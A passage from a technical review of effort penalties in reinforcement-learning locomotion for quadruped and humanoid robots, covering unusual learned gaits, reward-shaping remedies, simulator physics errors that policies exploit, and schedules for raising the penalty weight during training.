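They also restricted the robot's posture. An episode ended if the body sank below 0.28 m, rolled by more than 0.4 radians or pitched by more than 0.2. The target angles for the hips and knees had to stay within 0.4 radians of the standing pose, and those for the joints that move the legs sideways within 0.15. These limits made crawling and sprawling either impossible or poorly rewarded. The limit on target angles also caps torque, since a motionless knee at its standing angle can receive at most about 22 Nm with the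 stiffness they used. No term in the reward prescribes a gait, but the posture limits excluded many gaits that the reward alone would allow.

### Standing tall, dragging legs and hopping

Peri and colleagues obtained much stranger gaits from simulated quadrupeds when they minimized the sum of absolute torques. One policy stood as tall as it could and took short, rapid steps. Another used two legs and dragged the other two.

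The tall stance saves torque because it brings each knee closer to the line between hip and foot. If a 15 kg robot stands on four legs, each with two 0.2 m segments and its foot directly below the hip, each leg supports 36.8 N. With the hips 0.28 m above the ground, the knee is 0.143 m to one side of that line and needs 5.3 Nm of torque. With the hips at 0.38 m, the distance shrinks to 0.062 m and the torque to 2.3 Nm, which reduces the penalty by 56%.

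The short steps follow from the same geometry. At a height of 0.28 m, the foot can reach 0.29 m forward or backward before the leg is straight. At 0.38 m it can reach only 0.12 m, so the robot needs more than twice as many full-length steps to hold its speed. Swinging the legs faster takes extra torque, but if the legs are light, this can be less than the torque saved at the knees. A penalty on mechanical power would give a motionless robot no reason to straighten its knees.

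Dragging legs incurs a low penalty under a sum of absolute torques because the sum doesn't depend on how the legs share the load. In a given posture, the torque at each knee is proportional to the weight on that leg, so moving all the weight from four legs to two leaves the sum unchanged. The robot saves the torque that would have lifted and swung the other two legs, but it has to overcome their friction with the ground. If a trailing foot carries 5 N and the coefficient of friction is 0.6, the drag is 3 N, which the working legs can overcome with about 0.9 Nm of torque at a hip 0.3 m above the ground. A penalty on squared torque would discourage this gait because it favours spreading the load.

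Peri and colleagues used a method designed to reduce effort only in ways that leave the task reward unchanged, so an excessive penalty weight is not a good explanation for these gaits. A robot that dragged two legs at the right speed earned the same task reward as one that walked normally. Peri and colleagues do not report how often either gait appeared.

They also tried a mirror loss, a common way to encourage symmetry. It penalizes any difference between the policy's action in one state and the mirror image of its action in the mirrored state. The robot learned to hop, which satisfies the mirror loss perfectly. If the left and right legs are in the same position, the state is its own mirror image, so a perfectly symmetric policy has to move both sides identically. Only noise, a push or a clock signal can then start the legs alternating.

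A humanoid trained without an effort penalty can learn to hop instead of walk. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024), the humanoid Digit learned to jump with both feet when it was trained with a mirror loss and a reward that covered only velocity and orientation. The researchers found five changes that could each turn the hop into a walk. One of them, tuning the exploration noise, leaves the reward unchanged, so the reward alone did not determine whether the robot hopped or walked.

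### Recent results on humanoids

In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorized joints, under gravity tilted by up to 5 degrees, as if it were walking downhill. They also penalized positive mechanical work. Some of the resulting policies produced another odd gait, propelling the robot with one leg, and followed the commanded speed badly. Others walked, but with a substantially higher cost of transport.

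The tilt helps explain the one-legged movement. Over each metre, gravity supplies about 28.5 joules to the 33 kg robot, more than a quarter of the positive work the best policies needed per metre on level ground. The extra penalty does not apply to braking, so the robot could rely on gravity for much of the work and use its legs as little as possible. The higher-effort walk is harder to explain as a way to save effort, and may have been a local optimum.

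Choi and colleagues solved the problem with a reward for moving in the commanded direction at any speed within a broad band. This encouraged progress without prescribing a gait. On its own, the reward did not significantly change the cost of transport. Combined with the work penalty and the tilt, it lowered the cost of transport by 6.8% to 15.2%, depending on speed. They removed all three before the end of training. The robot also hopped with both feet when it had to walk backward slowly, so they added a penalty for having both feet in the air.

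An energy limit can also lead to straighter legs. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained BRUCE, a 70 cm tall humanoid, with a cap on the absolute power of its motors. On the real robot, the policy used 1.75 W at about 0.12 m/s, compared with 3.91 W for a policy trained with an ordinary energy penalty. The knees were straighter and under less torque, and the body bobbed less. Straight knees save power here because the robot is moving, and each degree of bending or straightening takes less work when the torque at the knee is lower.

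BRUCE did not learn to roll from heel to toe, as people do. Huang and colleagues argue that this gait would need more control effort and a higher foot lift on this robot. The ankle settings may also have discouraged it. The researchers made the ankles much less stiff than the knees to keep the robot stable on contact, so a target half a radian away produces only 0.75 Nm of torque, which leaves little force for pushing off with the toes.

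The simulated MIT Humanoid did learn to land on its heels and push off with its toes, although no reward term asked for it. Jeon, Heim and colleagues suggest in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that relatively soft joints may have forced this gait, but they did not test the explanation. The two robots differ in build, speed and reward, so comparing them cannot isolate a cause, but it does show that low-effort walking need not look the same on every body.

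### Repairs and their price

#### Lifting the feet

The usual remedy for dragging is a reward for foot height. *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) includes one specifically to prevent dragging. *BeamDojo* (2025), which trains a humanoid to walk on sparse footholds, gives typical formulas. At each step, the clearance term subtracts

(z − 0.1)²·s

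for each foot, where z is the foot's height in metres and s is its horizontal speed. When a foot lands, the air-time term adds t − 0.5, where t is the number of seconds the foot was in the air.

The clearance term deducts 0.01 points per step for a foot that slides along the ground at 1 m/s, and nothing for a foot that swings at a height of 10 cm or stays still. Even a good step incurs some penalty, because the foot passes through lower heights on its way up and down. The term therefore adds to the total penalty for walking and can make freezing more attractive.

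An air-time term alone does not prevent dragging. A foot that lands after 0.3 seconds in the air loses 0.2 points, but a foot that drags constantly never lands and loses nothing, so dragging scores better than quick, short steps. The term is better used to slow down the stepping. Van Marum and colleagues added one with a threshold of 0.4 seconds because their policies otherwise stepped too often.

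Designers can also overestimate the effort term's contribution when other reward terms shape the gait. Huang and colleagues trained one policy with an energy cap and another with an ordinary energy penalty, and rewarded both for lifting BRUCE's feet 3 cm, keeping them in the air and following a timetable of foot contacts. These shared rewards probably explain much of why both policies walked, but not why the energy cap gave straighter knees.

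#### Controlling posture

A base-height term rewards the robot for keeping its body at a chosen height, which would have prevented Peri and colleagues' tall stance, but the designer has to know the right height. Jeon and colleagues chose 0.60 m, and their robot's body height averaged 0.596 m while running. They also rewarded an upright torso and regular leg positions. When they increased the weights of these terms, up to tenfold, the robot favoured posture over the rest of its reward. The upright-torso term did the most harm, since a running body naturally sways and leans into turns.

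They compared these terms with a potential-based form, which rewards changes in posture instead of posture itself. If Φ is the posture reward in a given state, a step earns

Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

A robot earns points as it rises towards the target height and loses them when it sinks. Without discounting, the sum over an episode depends only on the first and last states, so the robot gains nothing by holding the target height throughout. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, the term has a small lasting effect, equivalent to 1% of the ordinary posture reward at the same weight. In this version, the robot ran at a height of 0.639 m, and changes in the weights affected its performance far less.

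In the same experiment, the robot ran with its legs turned inward when it was trained with only the basic rewards, which included a torque penalty. Jeon and colleagues think this gait made it steadier from side to side and helped it avoid ending the episode early in training. Adding the potential-based terms straightened the legs, even though those terms barely change which policy scores best. The inward-turned gait was therefore probably a local optimum, and the effort penalty may not have caused it.

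#### Requiring symmetry

A mirror loss encourages the robot to use both sides equally without specifying how either leg should move. BRUCE walked well when Huang and colleagues used both their symmetry requirement and the energy cap, but unnaturally when they kept only the cap. Their policy also received a clock signal, which can cue the left and right legs to move at different times. That may be why the mirror loss produced a walk for them and a hop for Peri and colleagues.

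Encouraging symmetry requires choosing a weight or a limit, and a robot with a damaged leg or an uneven load may do better with an asymmetric gait. The mirror loss allows such a gait if the policy can observe the damage or the load, but the policy cannot adapt to a difference it does not observe.

#### Imitating recorded motion

A motion prior replaces many of these terms with examples. A second network learns to distinguish recorded movement from the robot's, and the robot receives a style reward when the network cannot tell them apart. Instead of describing a good gait in formulas, the designer has to find suitable recordings and choose the weight of the style reward.

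Peri and colleagues recorded the Go2 walking and standing under its factory controller and trained new policies to move in a similar way. A policy trained by imitation alone, without an effort penalty, made large jumps on the real robot and did not complete a 3.66 m walk. With their method for reducing torque, the robot used about 12% less battery current while walking than it did under the factory controller, but with a hand-tuned torque penalty it used 9% more. Imitation therefore left the policies enough freedom to be either more or less efficient than the factory controller.

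Imitating recorded motion can also fail to protect the hardware. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) found that a humanoid with a motion prior still needed rewards for foot height and for not stumbling. When either was missing, the robot took faster steps and hit the ground with sharp peaks of force.

Imitation may waste energy, because a gait that suits the recorded body may not suit the robot. Choi and colleagues point out that people store energy in their tendons, while a robot's motors have to do most of the work at its joints. A robot that copies a person's movements may therefore need more motor work than one that learns its own gait.

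Their own results show the opposite. Adding a motion prior built from 127 recordings of people walking lowered the G1's cost of transport by about 12% at matched speeds. The robot stood more upright, while policies without the prior walked with bent knees. The knees' share of the positive work in the main leg joints fell from 31% to 17%, close to the 14–17% in human walking. The ankles' share doubled to 11%, still far below the human figure of 40–50%.

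In principle, a style reward cannot raise the best possible combined score for task and effort. If energy use falls when a designer adds one, either training without it had missed a better gait or the robot is saving energy by doing something else worse. Both may have happened here. The average speed error rose from 0.110 to 0.256 m/s, and the share of episodes in which the robot failed to make progress rose from almost zero to 16%. Choi and colleagues attribute this to slower acceleration. The basic reward also included terms for posture and joint motion, which may have favoured bent knees.

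The choice of recordings also mattered. They all showed forward walking, and with the motion prior alone, the robot moved sideways inefficiently and followed sideways commands poorly. Adding the tilted-gravity training improved this. Choi and colleagues suggest including recordings of sideways and backward walking.

### When an odd gait is a failure

A gait can look natural and still differ from a person's. *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits* (2026) found that a humanoid relied more on its knees and less on its ankles than people do, and that its gait was less symmetric, especially at low speeds. The paper suggests that relying more on the knees and less on the ankles may help the robot stay stable and hold the right speed without high peak power at the ankle. If so, forcing the robot to push off like a person could make it less efficient unless it also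 had springy feet.

A natural-looking walk can also waste energy. Digit's learned policies produced an ordinary walking gait, but they stomped and used at least 33 joules per metre more than the manufacturer's controller. Van Marum and colleagues suspect that the robot was constantly braced for a push. Some of the difference may also come from speed, since the manufacturer's controller walked at 0.74 m/s and the learned policies at more than 1 m/s.

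Here, an odd gait counts as degenerate only if it fails to do what the designer wanted. Dragging two legs usually does fail, because the working motors carry twice the load and, for the same posture, produce four times the heat in their windings, while the trailing feet wear down and catch on obstacles. The tall stance is harder to judge. It reduces torque, but a straight leg cannot extend further when the ground drops away and has little room to step out after a push. Peri and colleagues considered some of their odd gaits unsafe or impossible to use on the real robot.

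BRUCE's flat-footed walk is easier to call a success. In simulation, it withstood pushes about as well as the policy that used more energy, and on the real robot it cut power use by more than half. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that its low foot lift would be a problem on stairs, but the robot had not trained for stairs.

A style reward belongs in the task when the robot's movement has to look a certain way, as it does for a robot in costume. Otherwise the designer can test for practical faults directly, by measuring battery use, motor temperature and impact forces and by trying the robot on uneven ground. If dragging the feet fails only because they catch on bumps, training on bumpy ground addresses the fault without adding another weight to the reward. The robot may still walk oddly, but its gait will have been trained to cope with bumps.

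## Penalties and errors in the simulated physics

An effort penalty uses the effort a simulator calculates, which can differ from the effort a real robot would need. If the simulator records a huge force as zero, or holds the robot up with a force that no motor produced, a movement can score well in training and still be violent or impossible on hardware. Removing the penalty also causes problems, because the penalty discourages the many simulation-only movements that take a lot of effort.

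### How a simulator computes forces

A simulator divides time into short steps. Fu and colleagues used steps of 2.5 milliseconds, and their policy chose a new action every four steps. At each step the simulator calculates the torque from every motor and checks whether any part of the body has touched the ground or any joint has reached the end of its range. If so, it adds forces to stop that part or joint from moving further. It then updates the speeds and positions.

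The update can create energy from nothing. The simplest rule, Euler's method, treats speeds and forces as constant during a step. For a weight that swings on a frictionless spring f times a second, each step of h seconds multiplies the energy by

1 + (2π·f·h)²

With 5 ms steps, a simulated weight that swings once a second gains about 22% in energy every second. If it swings five times a second, its energy grows about 130-fold every second. Halving the step reduces these gains to about 10% and 12-fold. Robot simulators now generally use variants of the method that avoid this steady growth, but faster movement still tends to produce larger errors.

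Contacts cause errors because a simulator may not detect one until the end of a time step. With 5 ms steps, a foot coming down at 1 m/s can already be 5 mm below the floor. If the simulator removes this overlap within the next step, it moves the foot up at 1 m/s, as if the foot had bounced off a perfect spring. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025), which trains a humanoid to copy people in videos, uses 5 ms steps and limits the correction speed to 0.1 m/s. With that limit, the foot in this example would leave the floor with 1% as much energy.

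When a joint passes the end of its range, the simulator applies a torque that pushes it back. Penalty formulas based on motor torque, mechanical power or motor heat don't include this torque, because it comes from the simulated stop and not from the motor.

*Towards bridging the gap* shows how far real motors can fall short of the instant response that a simple simulator assumes. On a test bench, a heavily loaded hip motor from a 52 kg quadruped moved only about a fifth as far as commanded when the target position oscillated at 10 Hz. For both this robot and ANYmal, the best-fitting delay between command and response was 7.5 ms, three quarters of the 10 ms for which Fu and colleagues' policy held each action.

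### When the simulator records too little force

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the clearest case of a search exploiting the cost itself. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to produce software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. Feldt used evolutionary search, which scores many candidate programs and makes altered copies of the better ones. A good program had to stop the aircraft without putting much stress on it, the hook, the cable or the pilot.

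The search almost immediately found programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. They produced a force so large that the number overflowed the space the computer had for it and rolled over to zero. If a counter can hold values only up to 65,535, for example, it records a force of 65,536 units as 0. The simulator therefore reported no stress when the force was enormous. (Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point numbers overflow to infinity, so the program may have converted the force to an integer.)

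The calculation needed fixing. A larger weight on stress would have made the problem worse by increasing the advantage of a force recorded as zero. The case is only a partial precedent for robots trained with effort penalties, since Feldt did not use reinforcement learning and the score measured stress on the aircraft rather than actuator effort.

A penalty on signed power could create a similar opportunity in a legged robot, because it rewards the motor for braking a leg that a contact error has pushed. Agarwal and colleagues switched to an absolute value for this reason. With their weight of 0.0001, 100 W of braking would have earned only 0.01 points per step, compared with up to 2.45 for walking at 0.35 m/s. With Fu and colleagues' weight of 0.04, the same braking would earn 4 points, more than half the survival bonus at their slowest target speed. Neither group reports a policy that exploited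 signed power in this way.

There are few documented cases of an effort penalty leading a policy to exploit a physics error. There is stronger evidence that policies use support that the simulator provides as intended but the penalty does not cover.

### Support that the penalty leaves out

Simulated people can save effort by resting on their joint limits. Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, trained detailed models of the human skeleton and muscles to walk while penalizing muscle activity. The models could massively over-extend their knees, which kept the leg straight with little muscle activity. A larger effort penalty would have increased the advantage of this posture.

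Schumacher and colleagues instead added a penalty, which they call pain, on the torque from each joint limit and the vertical force of the ground on each foot. The ground force counts only when it exceeds 1.2 times body weight, so the penalty disappears when the gait is close to natural. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates this reward, with joint-limit torque still separate from effort.

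Exempting support at a joint limit from the effort penalty can be reasonable. *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (2021) deliberately gives its walking model a knee-locking torque that does not count as effort, because bones and ligaments resist over-extension in people. The torque acts only when the knee is fully straight and cannot add energy. The problem in Schumacher and colleagues' models was that the knee could extend far past straight and nothing in the reward represented injury.

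Other gait simulations also restrict passive joint forces. *Minimization of metabolic cost of transport predicts changes in gait mechanics* uses evolutionary search to minimize energy use, with penalties that keep passive forces in the knee and ankle within physiological limits. *Estimating the contribution of musculoskeletal impairments to altered gait kinematics* minimizes squared passive torque along with metabolic energy. Both are sensible precautions, but neither is another observed case of the exploit.

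Recent work in reinforcement learning takes similar precautions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* (2026) penalizes each knee by

k·max(0, −θ)²

where θ is the knee's bend in radians, zero is straight, and the joint limit is at −0.1. The penalty begins as soon as the knee passes straight and grows to 0.01·k at the limit. If the simulated stop pushes back only from the limit onward, the knee never receives support without a penalty.

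*Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) penalizes joints near their limits so that the policy cannot rely on unrealistic or unsafe positions. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* mentions two penalties against exploiting the simulator's physics but does not identify them. Its reward terms include penalties for joints beyond 98% of their range, for collisions, and for feet that move while touching the ground.

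A robot that walks on nearly straight legs may also really be saving energy. After *Towards bridging the gap* fitted its simulator to the real ANYmal, the robot learned to walk with straighter knees. Its measured cost of transport was 1.27, compared with 1.86 for an earlier policy. The earlier figure came from an older model of the robot, so the new gait may not account for the whole difference. But the robot was running on a real battery on a 400 m track, so the low-effort gait was not an artefact of the simulation.

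The same method keeps the motors from pushing a joint against its stop. As the joint approaches its limit, the controller moves any target beyond the limit back towards the limit, until the motor no longer pulls the joint that way. The controller does this in simulation and on the robot. The reward also falls by 1 point for each step in which a joint reaches a limit, while perfect tracking of the speed and turning commands adds only 0.4.

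#### Braking against the ground

A motor penalty also does not count energy lost in impacts with the ground. A robot going downstairs has to lose energy, either by braking with its motors or by hitting the steps. Under an absolute power penalty, braking with the motors lowers the reward, but hitting the steps does not unless the reward has another term for impacts.

Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy without vision. The real robot got down the stairs every time, but it did so by falling onto each step and then steadying itself. The impacts detached its rear right hip. The policy's reward included penalties on mechanical work and on abrupt changes in foot force, but neither was strong enough to prevent the damage. Lack of vision was probably the main reason for the falling gait, since a robot that can't see the next step can't easily lower a foot onto it, but the work penalty also did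 not discourage hard landings.

*Towards bridging the gap* adds a penalty on foot speed at touchdown to discourage braking by impact, which wears the gears and makes noise. At full weight, the penalty subtracts 0.1 points when a foot lands at 1 m/s, which is a quarter of the maximum reward per step for following commands.

### What happens without a penalty

Every policy that Fu and colleagues trained without the energy term made the simulated robot tap its feet at high frequency. In one of the runs they show, the robot fell off the terrain after four seconds. They say the tapping wastes energy, could burn out the motors and would not transfer to the real robot.

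The tapping shows that the energy term prevented a bad gait, but not that the gait exploited a simulator error. Without the energy term, rapid tapping carries no penalty, and it might have earned a high reward in a perfect simulator too. Fu and colleagues report no hardware trials of these policies, but their prediction is plausible because a real motor's delay and inertia would weaken or mistime such rapid movements.

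If the rest of the training was unchanged, the tapping also persisted when the physics was randomized. The normal settings varied friction between 0.6 and 1.2 and motor strength by 5% either way. A gait that depends on the motors responding almost instantly can work throughout that range, because slightly weaker motors still respond quickly.

Peri and colleagues tested on a real Go2 robot a policy trained without a torque penalty. It stood without trouble, drawing about 14% less current than the factory controller, but it made large, unsafe jumps instead of completing its walk. In simulation it had performed about as well as the two policies trained to reduce torque, and its training had included standard randomization and the imitation reward.

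The policy's commands probably produced ordinary walking in simulation but jumps on the robot. Jumping would have scored poorly in simulation because the reward subtracted twice the square of the body's vertical speed. Moving up at 1 m/s would have lost 2 points, more than the 1.5 available for following the forward speed. A torque penalty would reduce the mismatch by keeping the commands small, so that errors in the motor model have less effect. Peri and colleagues don't identify the cause, and they describe only one policy at this setting.

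*Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) reports a similar failure in a humanoid that had to stand up from the ground. An earlier method that ignored torque and control limits succeeded about as often in simulation as the paper's own method. But its robot got up very fast and then kept jumping, with movements too unstable to try on the real machine.

### How far a penalty protects

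The break-even comparison between effort and task reward also applies to exploits. Suppose a robot can use a contact error to correct a shortfall of 0.1 m/s in its speed. Under Fu and colleagues' reward, the correction adds 2 points per step, so with λ = 0.04 the exploit increases the total reward if it needs less than 50 W of extra power. The penalty would deter violent stamping that needs 500 W, which would lose 20 points per step, but not a slight vibration that needs 5 W and would lose only 0.2.

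The penalty can even favour a low-power exploit over normal walking. Replacing a 40 W gait with the vibration saves 35 W, which reduces the penalty by 1.4 points per step. Raising λ increases that advantage.

Lehman and colleagues describe low-effort movements of this kind, although again from evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning. In Karl Sims's early simulations, errors in Euler's method let swimming creatures gain energy by quickly twitching small parts of their bodies. Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed those cells out, which made the robots vibrate swiftly across the floor. A penalty on actuator effort would not have counted the force from the ground.

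The formula for the penalty also affects how well it deters violent movement. A squared penalty grows without limit, but some designers use a bounded term instead. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* rewards smooth torque with three terms, the largest of which is

exp(−0.001·d²)

where d is the combined change in joint torque since the previous control step, in Nm. A change of 10 Nm loses about 0.10 points, a change of 50 Nm loses 0.92 and a change of 100 Nm loses 1.00. Beyond 50 Nm, additional violence costs almost nothing. A squared penalty would be four times as large at 100 Nm as at 50.

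A penalty also cannot replace a good motor model. *Towards bridging the gap* trained three policies for ANYmal with identical rewards, including a penalty on energy. One trained in a simulator without a model of the motors' behaviour, one with a neural network that predicted this behaviour, and one in the fitted simulator. When told to walk forward at 1 m/s, the robot using the policy trained without a motor model went out of control within about three seconds, and a crane had to catch it. The other two policies both walked at about 0.85 m/s. None of the policies had trained with randomized dynamics, which might have helped the one that failed.

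Stricter penalties can also keep a policy from learning the task. In the getting-up study, a policy that trained from the start with every restriction meant to make it safe on hardware never learned to stand up.

### Other remedies

#### Randomized physics

Varying simulator settings such as friction and floor height discourages a policy from relying on their exact values. In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization*, Bogdanovic, Khadiv and Righetti (2021) trained policies for hopping and bounding on Solo8, a small open-source quadruped. Their initial policies worked in simulation but failed on the robot, which stayed still, shook or hit the ground hard.

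They then continued training while moving the floor up or down by as much as 5 cm, about a fifth of the leg's length, and varying its friction from 0.5 to 1.0. The resulting policies worked on the real robot without randomization of the robot's own properties. However, this second stage also added a new task reward, a wider range of starting positions, and rewards for smooth torque and gentle contact, so the experiment does not show how much randomizing the floor contributed.

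Randomization cannot expose an error that is the same in every version of the simulator. If the friction varies but the time step does not, a policy can still rely on errors caused by the time step. Varying the friction also does not add a penalty for resting on a joint limit.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) attributes most of the difference between simulation and reality to motor behaviour and communication delays, though it says contact errors also do significant harm. Its method disturbs the joint torques during training. This addresses unrealistic motors more directly than varying the floor does, and it can imitate errors that a fixed list of physical settings leaves out.

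#### Realistic motors

A torque limit prevents violent movements however much reward they would earn, but the limit is difficult to choose. Reda and colleagues describe an experiment that multiplied the default torque limits of simulated characters by factors between 0.6 and 1.6. Higher limits led to higher rewards. Lower limits made the characters more likely to get stuck in a local optimum, and below a certain limit they could not walk.

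A fixed limit is also a crude description of a motor or muscle. *Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation* (2019) learned limits from a model of human muscles. These limits produced more humanlike movement than a constant range for each joint, and they didn't need retuning for each task.

For real robots, designers can fit the motor model to measurements. *Towards bridging the gap* recorded each robot moving its legs in the air for about 20 seconds, then searched for the parameter values that best reproduced the movement. The parameters were the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of each joint, plus one delay for the whole robot, which comes to 49 for twelve joints. The search took 10 to 24 hours on one GPU.

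The recordings contained no contact with the ground, so the fit could not correct contact errors. The policies still walked on the real robots, which suggests that errors in the motor model were the larger problem for ordinary walking. The reward's penalty on hard landings may also have discouraged movements where contact errors matter most.

#### Smaller time steps

Shorter steps reduce both integration errors and how far a foot can sink into the floor, but halving the step roughly doubles the computation. Cheney and colleagues changed the rule for choosing the time step, added damping at the ground, and raised the minimum body size. Other errors need a different repair, such as the bug in the collision code that let Sims's creatures throw themselves into the air by knocking two of their own corners together.

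A designer can check whether a trained policy depends on the time step by running it with steps half as long, while keeping the rate at which it chooses actions the same. If its speed, energy use or rate of falling changes sharply, the policy probably relies on numerical errors. A policy can pass this check and still depend on an unrealistic motor.

#### Tests on hardware

A policy that works well in a more detailed simulation can still perform poorly on a real robot. In the getting-up study, one policy trained with simplified shapes for the robot's body worked well in simulation with the full shapes but transferred poorly to the real robot.

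Hardware tests catch errors that nobody thought to model, but violent policies can break the robot, as the falls downstairs did. An effort penalty helps by making the first trials gentler. It also helps to start with the robot hanging from a crane, and to compare the measured torques and joint movements with the simulated ones before allowing higher speeds. This comparison can reveal that a low-effort movement relies on a simulator error, even though the movement may look harmless.

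## Raising the penalty during training

A robot can get stuck standing still if its first clumsy movements lose more reward than they gain. To avoid this, the designer can start with a low penalty weight λ and raise it once the robot has learned to walk. Training then only has to reduce the effort of an existing gait. A rule that changes λ in this way is called a penalty schedule.

This can work with the exponential tracking reward. At a command of 1 m/s, with effort proportional to speed, standing still is a local optimum above a penalty of 0.15 per m/s but the global optimum only above 1.05, as calculated earlier. Suppose the designer wants a final penalty between these, at 0.45. If training starts at 30% of that, or 0.135, moving faster increases the reward until the robot reaches nearly 1 m/s. When the penalty then rises to 0.45, the best speed falls only to about 0.94 m/s.

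Raising the penalty gradually cannot fix a reward whose final penalty makes standing still the best policy. At 1.5 per m/s, a motionless robot earns 0.018 per step, while one walking at 0.77 m/s earns −0.35. A robot already walking when the penalty rises might still keep walking, because 0.77 m/s is a local optimum, where small changes in speed lower the reward. The schedule would then hide the faulty reward, and a larger update or more exploration noise could still make the robot freeze. Above about 1.72 per m/s, walking is no longer even a local optimum.

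### Fixed schedules

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, used a schedule to train the ANYmal quadruped. They explain that a low penalty on torque and joint speed produces unnatural motion, while a high one produces a robot that stands still, because standing is already a good local optimum when motion is expensive. They therefore multiplied the penalties by a factor k, which started at 0.3 and changed after every training iteration:

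k ← k^0.997

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power just below 1 moves it slightly closer to 1. After j iterations, the factor is 0.3^(0.997^j).

| Iteration | Factor k |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.41 |
| 300 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |

The factor scales the penalties on torque, joint speed, foot clearance, foot slip, body tilt and sudden changes in torque. It also scales the random disturbances. The terms for following the commanded speed and turning rate keep their full weight throughout training.

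The schedule has two settings, a starting value and an exponent. Hwangbo and colleagues advise choosing a starting value low enough to prevent the robot from standing still, which a designer can check by watching the first hundred iterations. The exponent should bring the factor to about 0.9 or higher by the end of training, so the designer needs a rough estimate of training length. With an exponent of 0.997, the factor reaches 0.9 after 811 iterations, and a run half as long would need about 0.994. Hwangbo and colleagues suspect that many other rules that rise steadily towards 1 would work about as well.

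In a test on the real robot with random commands, the resulting policy used an average of 8.23 Nm of torque and 78.1 W of mechanical power, compared with 11.7 Nm and 97.3 W for the best existing model-based controller. It also followed the commands more closely. The two controllers differ in almost every respect, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the schedule itself.

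Aractingi and colleagues provide a more direct test. Their Solo12 robot could learn to ignore the commanded speed and stand still, which kept several penalties low. They changed the reward to

r = r_vel − k·r_pen

where r_vel is the reward for following the command and r_pen is the sum of all the penalties. The factor k rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.

Three runs with the schedule ended with a higher average reward and less variation between runs than three runs without it. The runs without the schedule kept the penalties low but followed the commands poorly. Since k is 1 at the end, both groups finished under the same full reward, so the search without the schedule had failed to find better policies that existed. Rewards from early in training are less useful for comparing the groups, because k reduces the penalties in only one of them.

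A separate, slower factor also increased the sensor noise and the range of commanded speeds during training. Slow commands should help a robot leave a standstill, so if the runs without the penalty schedule also lacked this gradual increase in speed range, some of the improvement came from the slow early commands.

Aractingi and colleagues also trained a policy for speed alone, with no penalties at any stage. It followed the commands completely but scored very low under the full reward, which includes the penalties. A schedule that starts at zero may therefore leave the robot with a wasteful gait that later training has to undo. Starting at 0.3, as Hwangbo and colleagues did, restrains the first gaits a little but leaves some incentive to stand still.

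Even with the schedule, training still failed at power-loss weights above 10, which Aractingi and colleagues attribute to an ill-defined reward.

### Schedules that respond to performance

A fixed schedule keeps raising the penalty whether or not the robot has learned to walk. In *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, Schumacher and colleagues instead made the penalty's weight depend on how well their muscle-driven human models were walking. A penalty strong enough to produce efficient walking late in training caused performance to collapse when they applied it from the start.

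After each episode, their program updates a running average of the task return, giving the latest episode a weight of 0.2 and the previous average a weight of 0.8. It then does one of three things:

- If the average is below 1,000, it lowers the effort weight by one step.
- If the average has been above 1,000 for some time, it raises the effort weight by one step.
- If the average has only recently risen above 1,000, it leaves the effort weight alone and makes the step 10% smaller.

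The initial step is 0.0009. A second running average tracks how often performance has recently been above the threshold, and the program starts raising the weight once this average passes one half. After a long spell of poor performance, the average takes four episodes to pass one half, so the step shrinks to 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of its previous size. At the reduced step of 0.00059, the weight needs about 850 good episodes to reach 0.5. Each time the model loses its gait and recovers, later changes to the weight are smaller, which should damp any cycle of learning to walk and forgetting how.

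As printed, the rule sets no lower limit on the weight. The weight starts at zero and performance starts below the threshold, so the first updates would make the weight negative and reward effort. An implementation needs to keep the weight from falling below zero.

The threshold also has to separate walking from standing. At a speed v below the target of 1.2 m/s, a model receives a reward of exp(−(v − 1.2)²) per step, and above the target it receives 1. A model that stands still receives 0.237 per step, so it would need more than 4,200 steps to reach a return of 1,000, while a model walking at the target speed needs 1,000. If episodes were longer than about 4,200 steps, a model could trigger an increase in the effort weight by standing still.

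The schedule changes only the weight of the penalty on the cube of muscle activity. The penalties on abrupt changes in muscle signals and on the number of active muscles stay fixed. Changes in the weight are triggered by the task return, which excludes effort, so raising the penalty cannot by itself make performance appear worse.

The same settings worked for four models with 18 to 90 muscles, in two simulators. The weight rose more slowly for the complex models and levelled off at lower values. A fixed schedule would have needed separate tuning for each model to match this. When Schumacher and colleagues removed the scheduled term, muscle activity was higher. They also tried a constant effort weight, which sometimes produced low muscle activity but less human-like gaits.

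Some models walked more naturally than others. The planar model's joint angles and ground forces fell within the normal human range for 67% of the gait cycle on average, compared with 43% for the 80-muscle model and 50% for the 90-muscle model. These results come from the most humanlike policy saved at any point in ten training runs, so a typical run would probably do worse.

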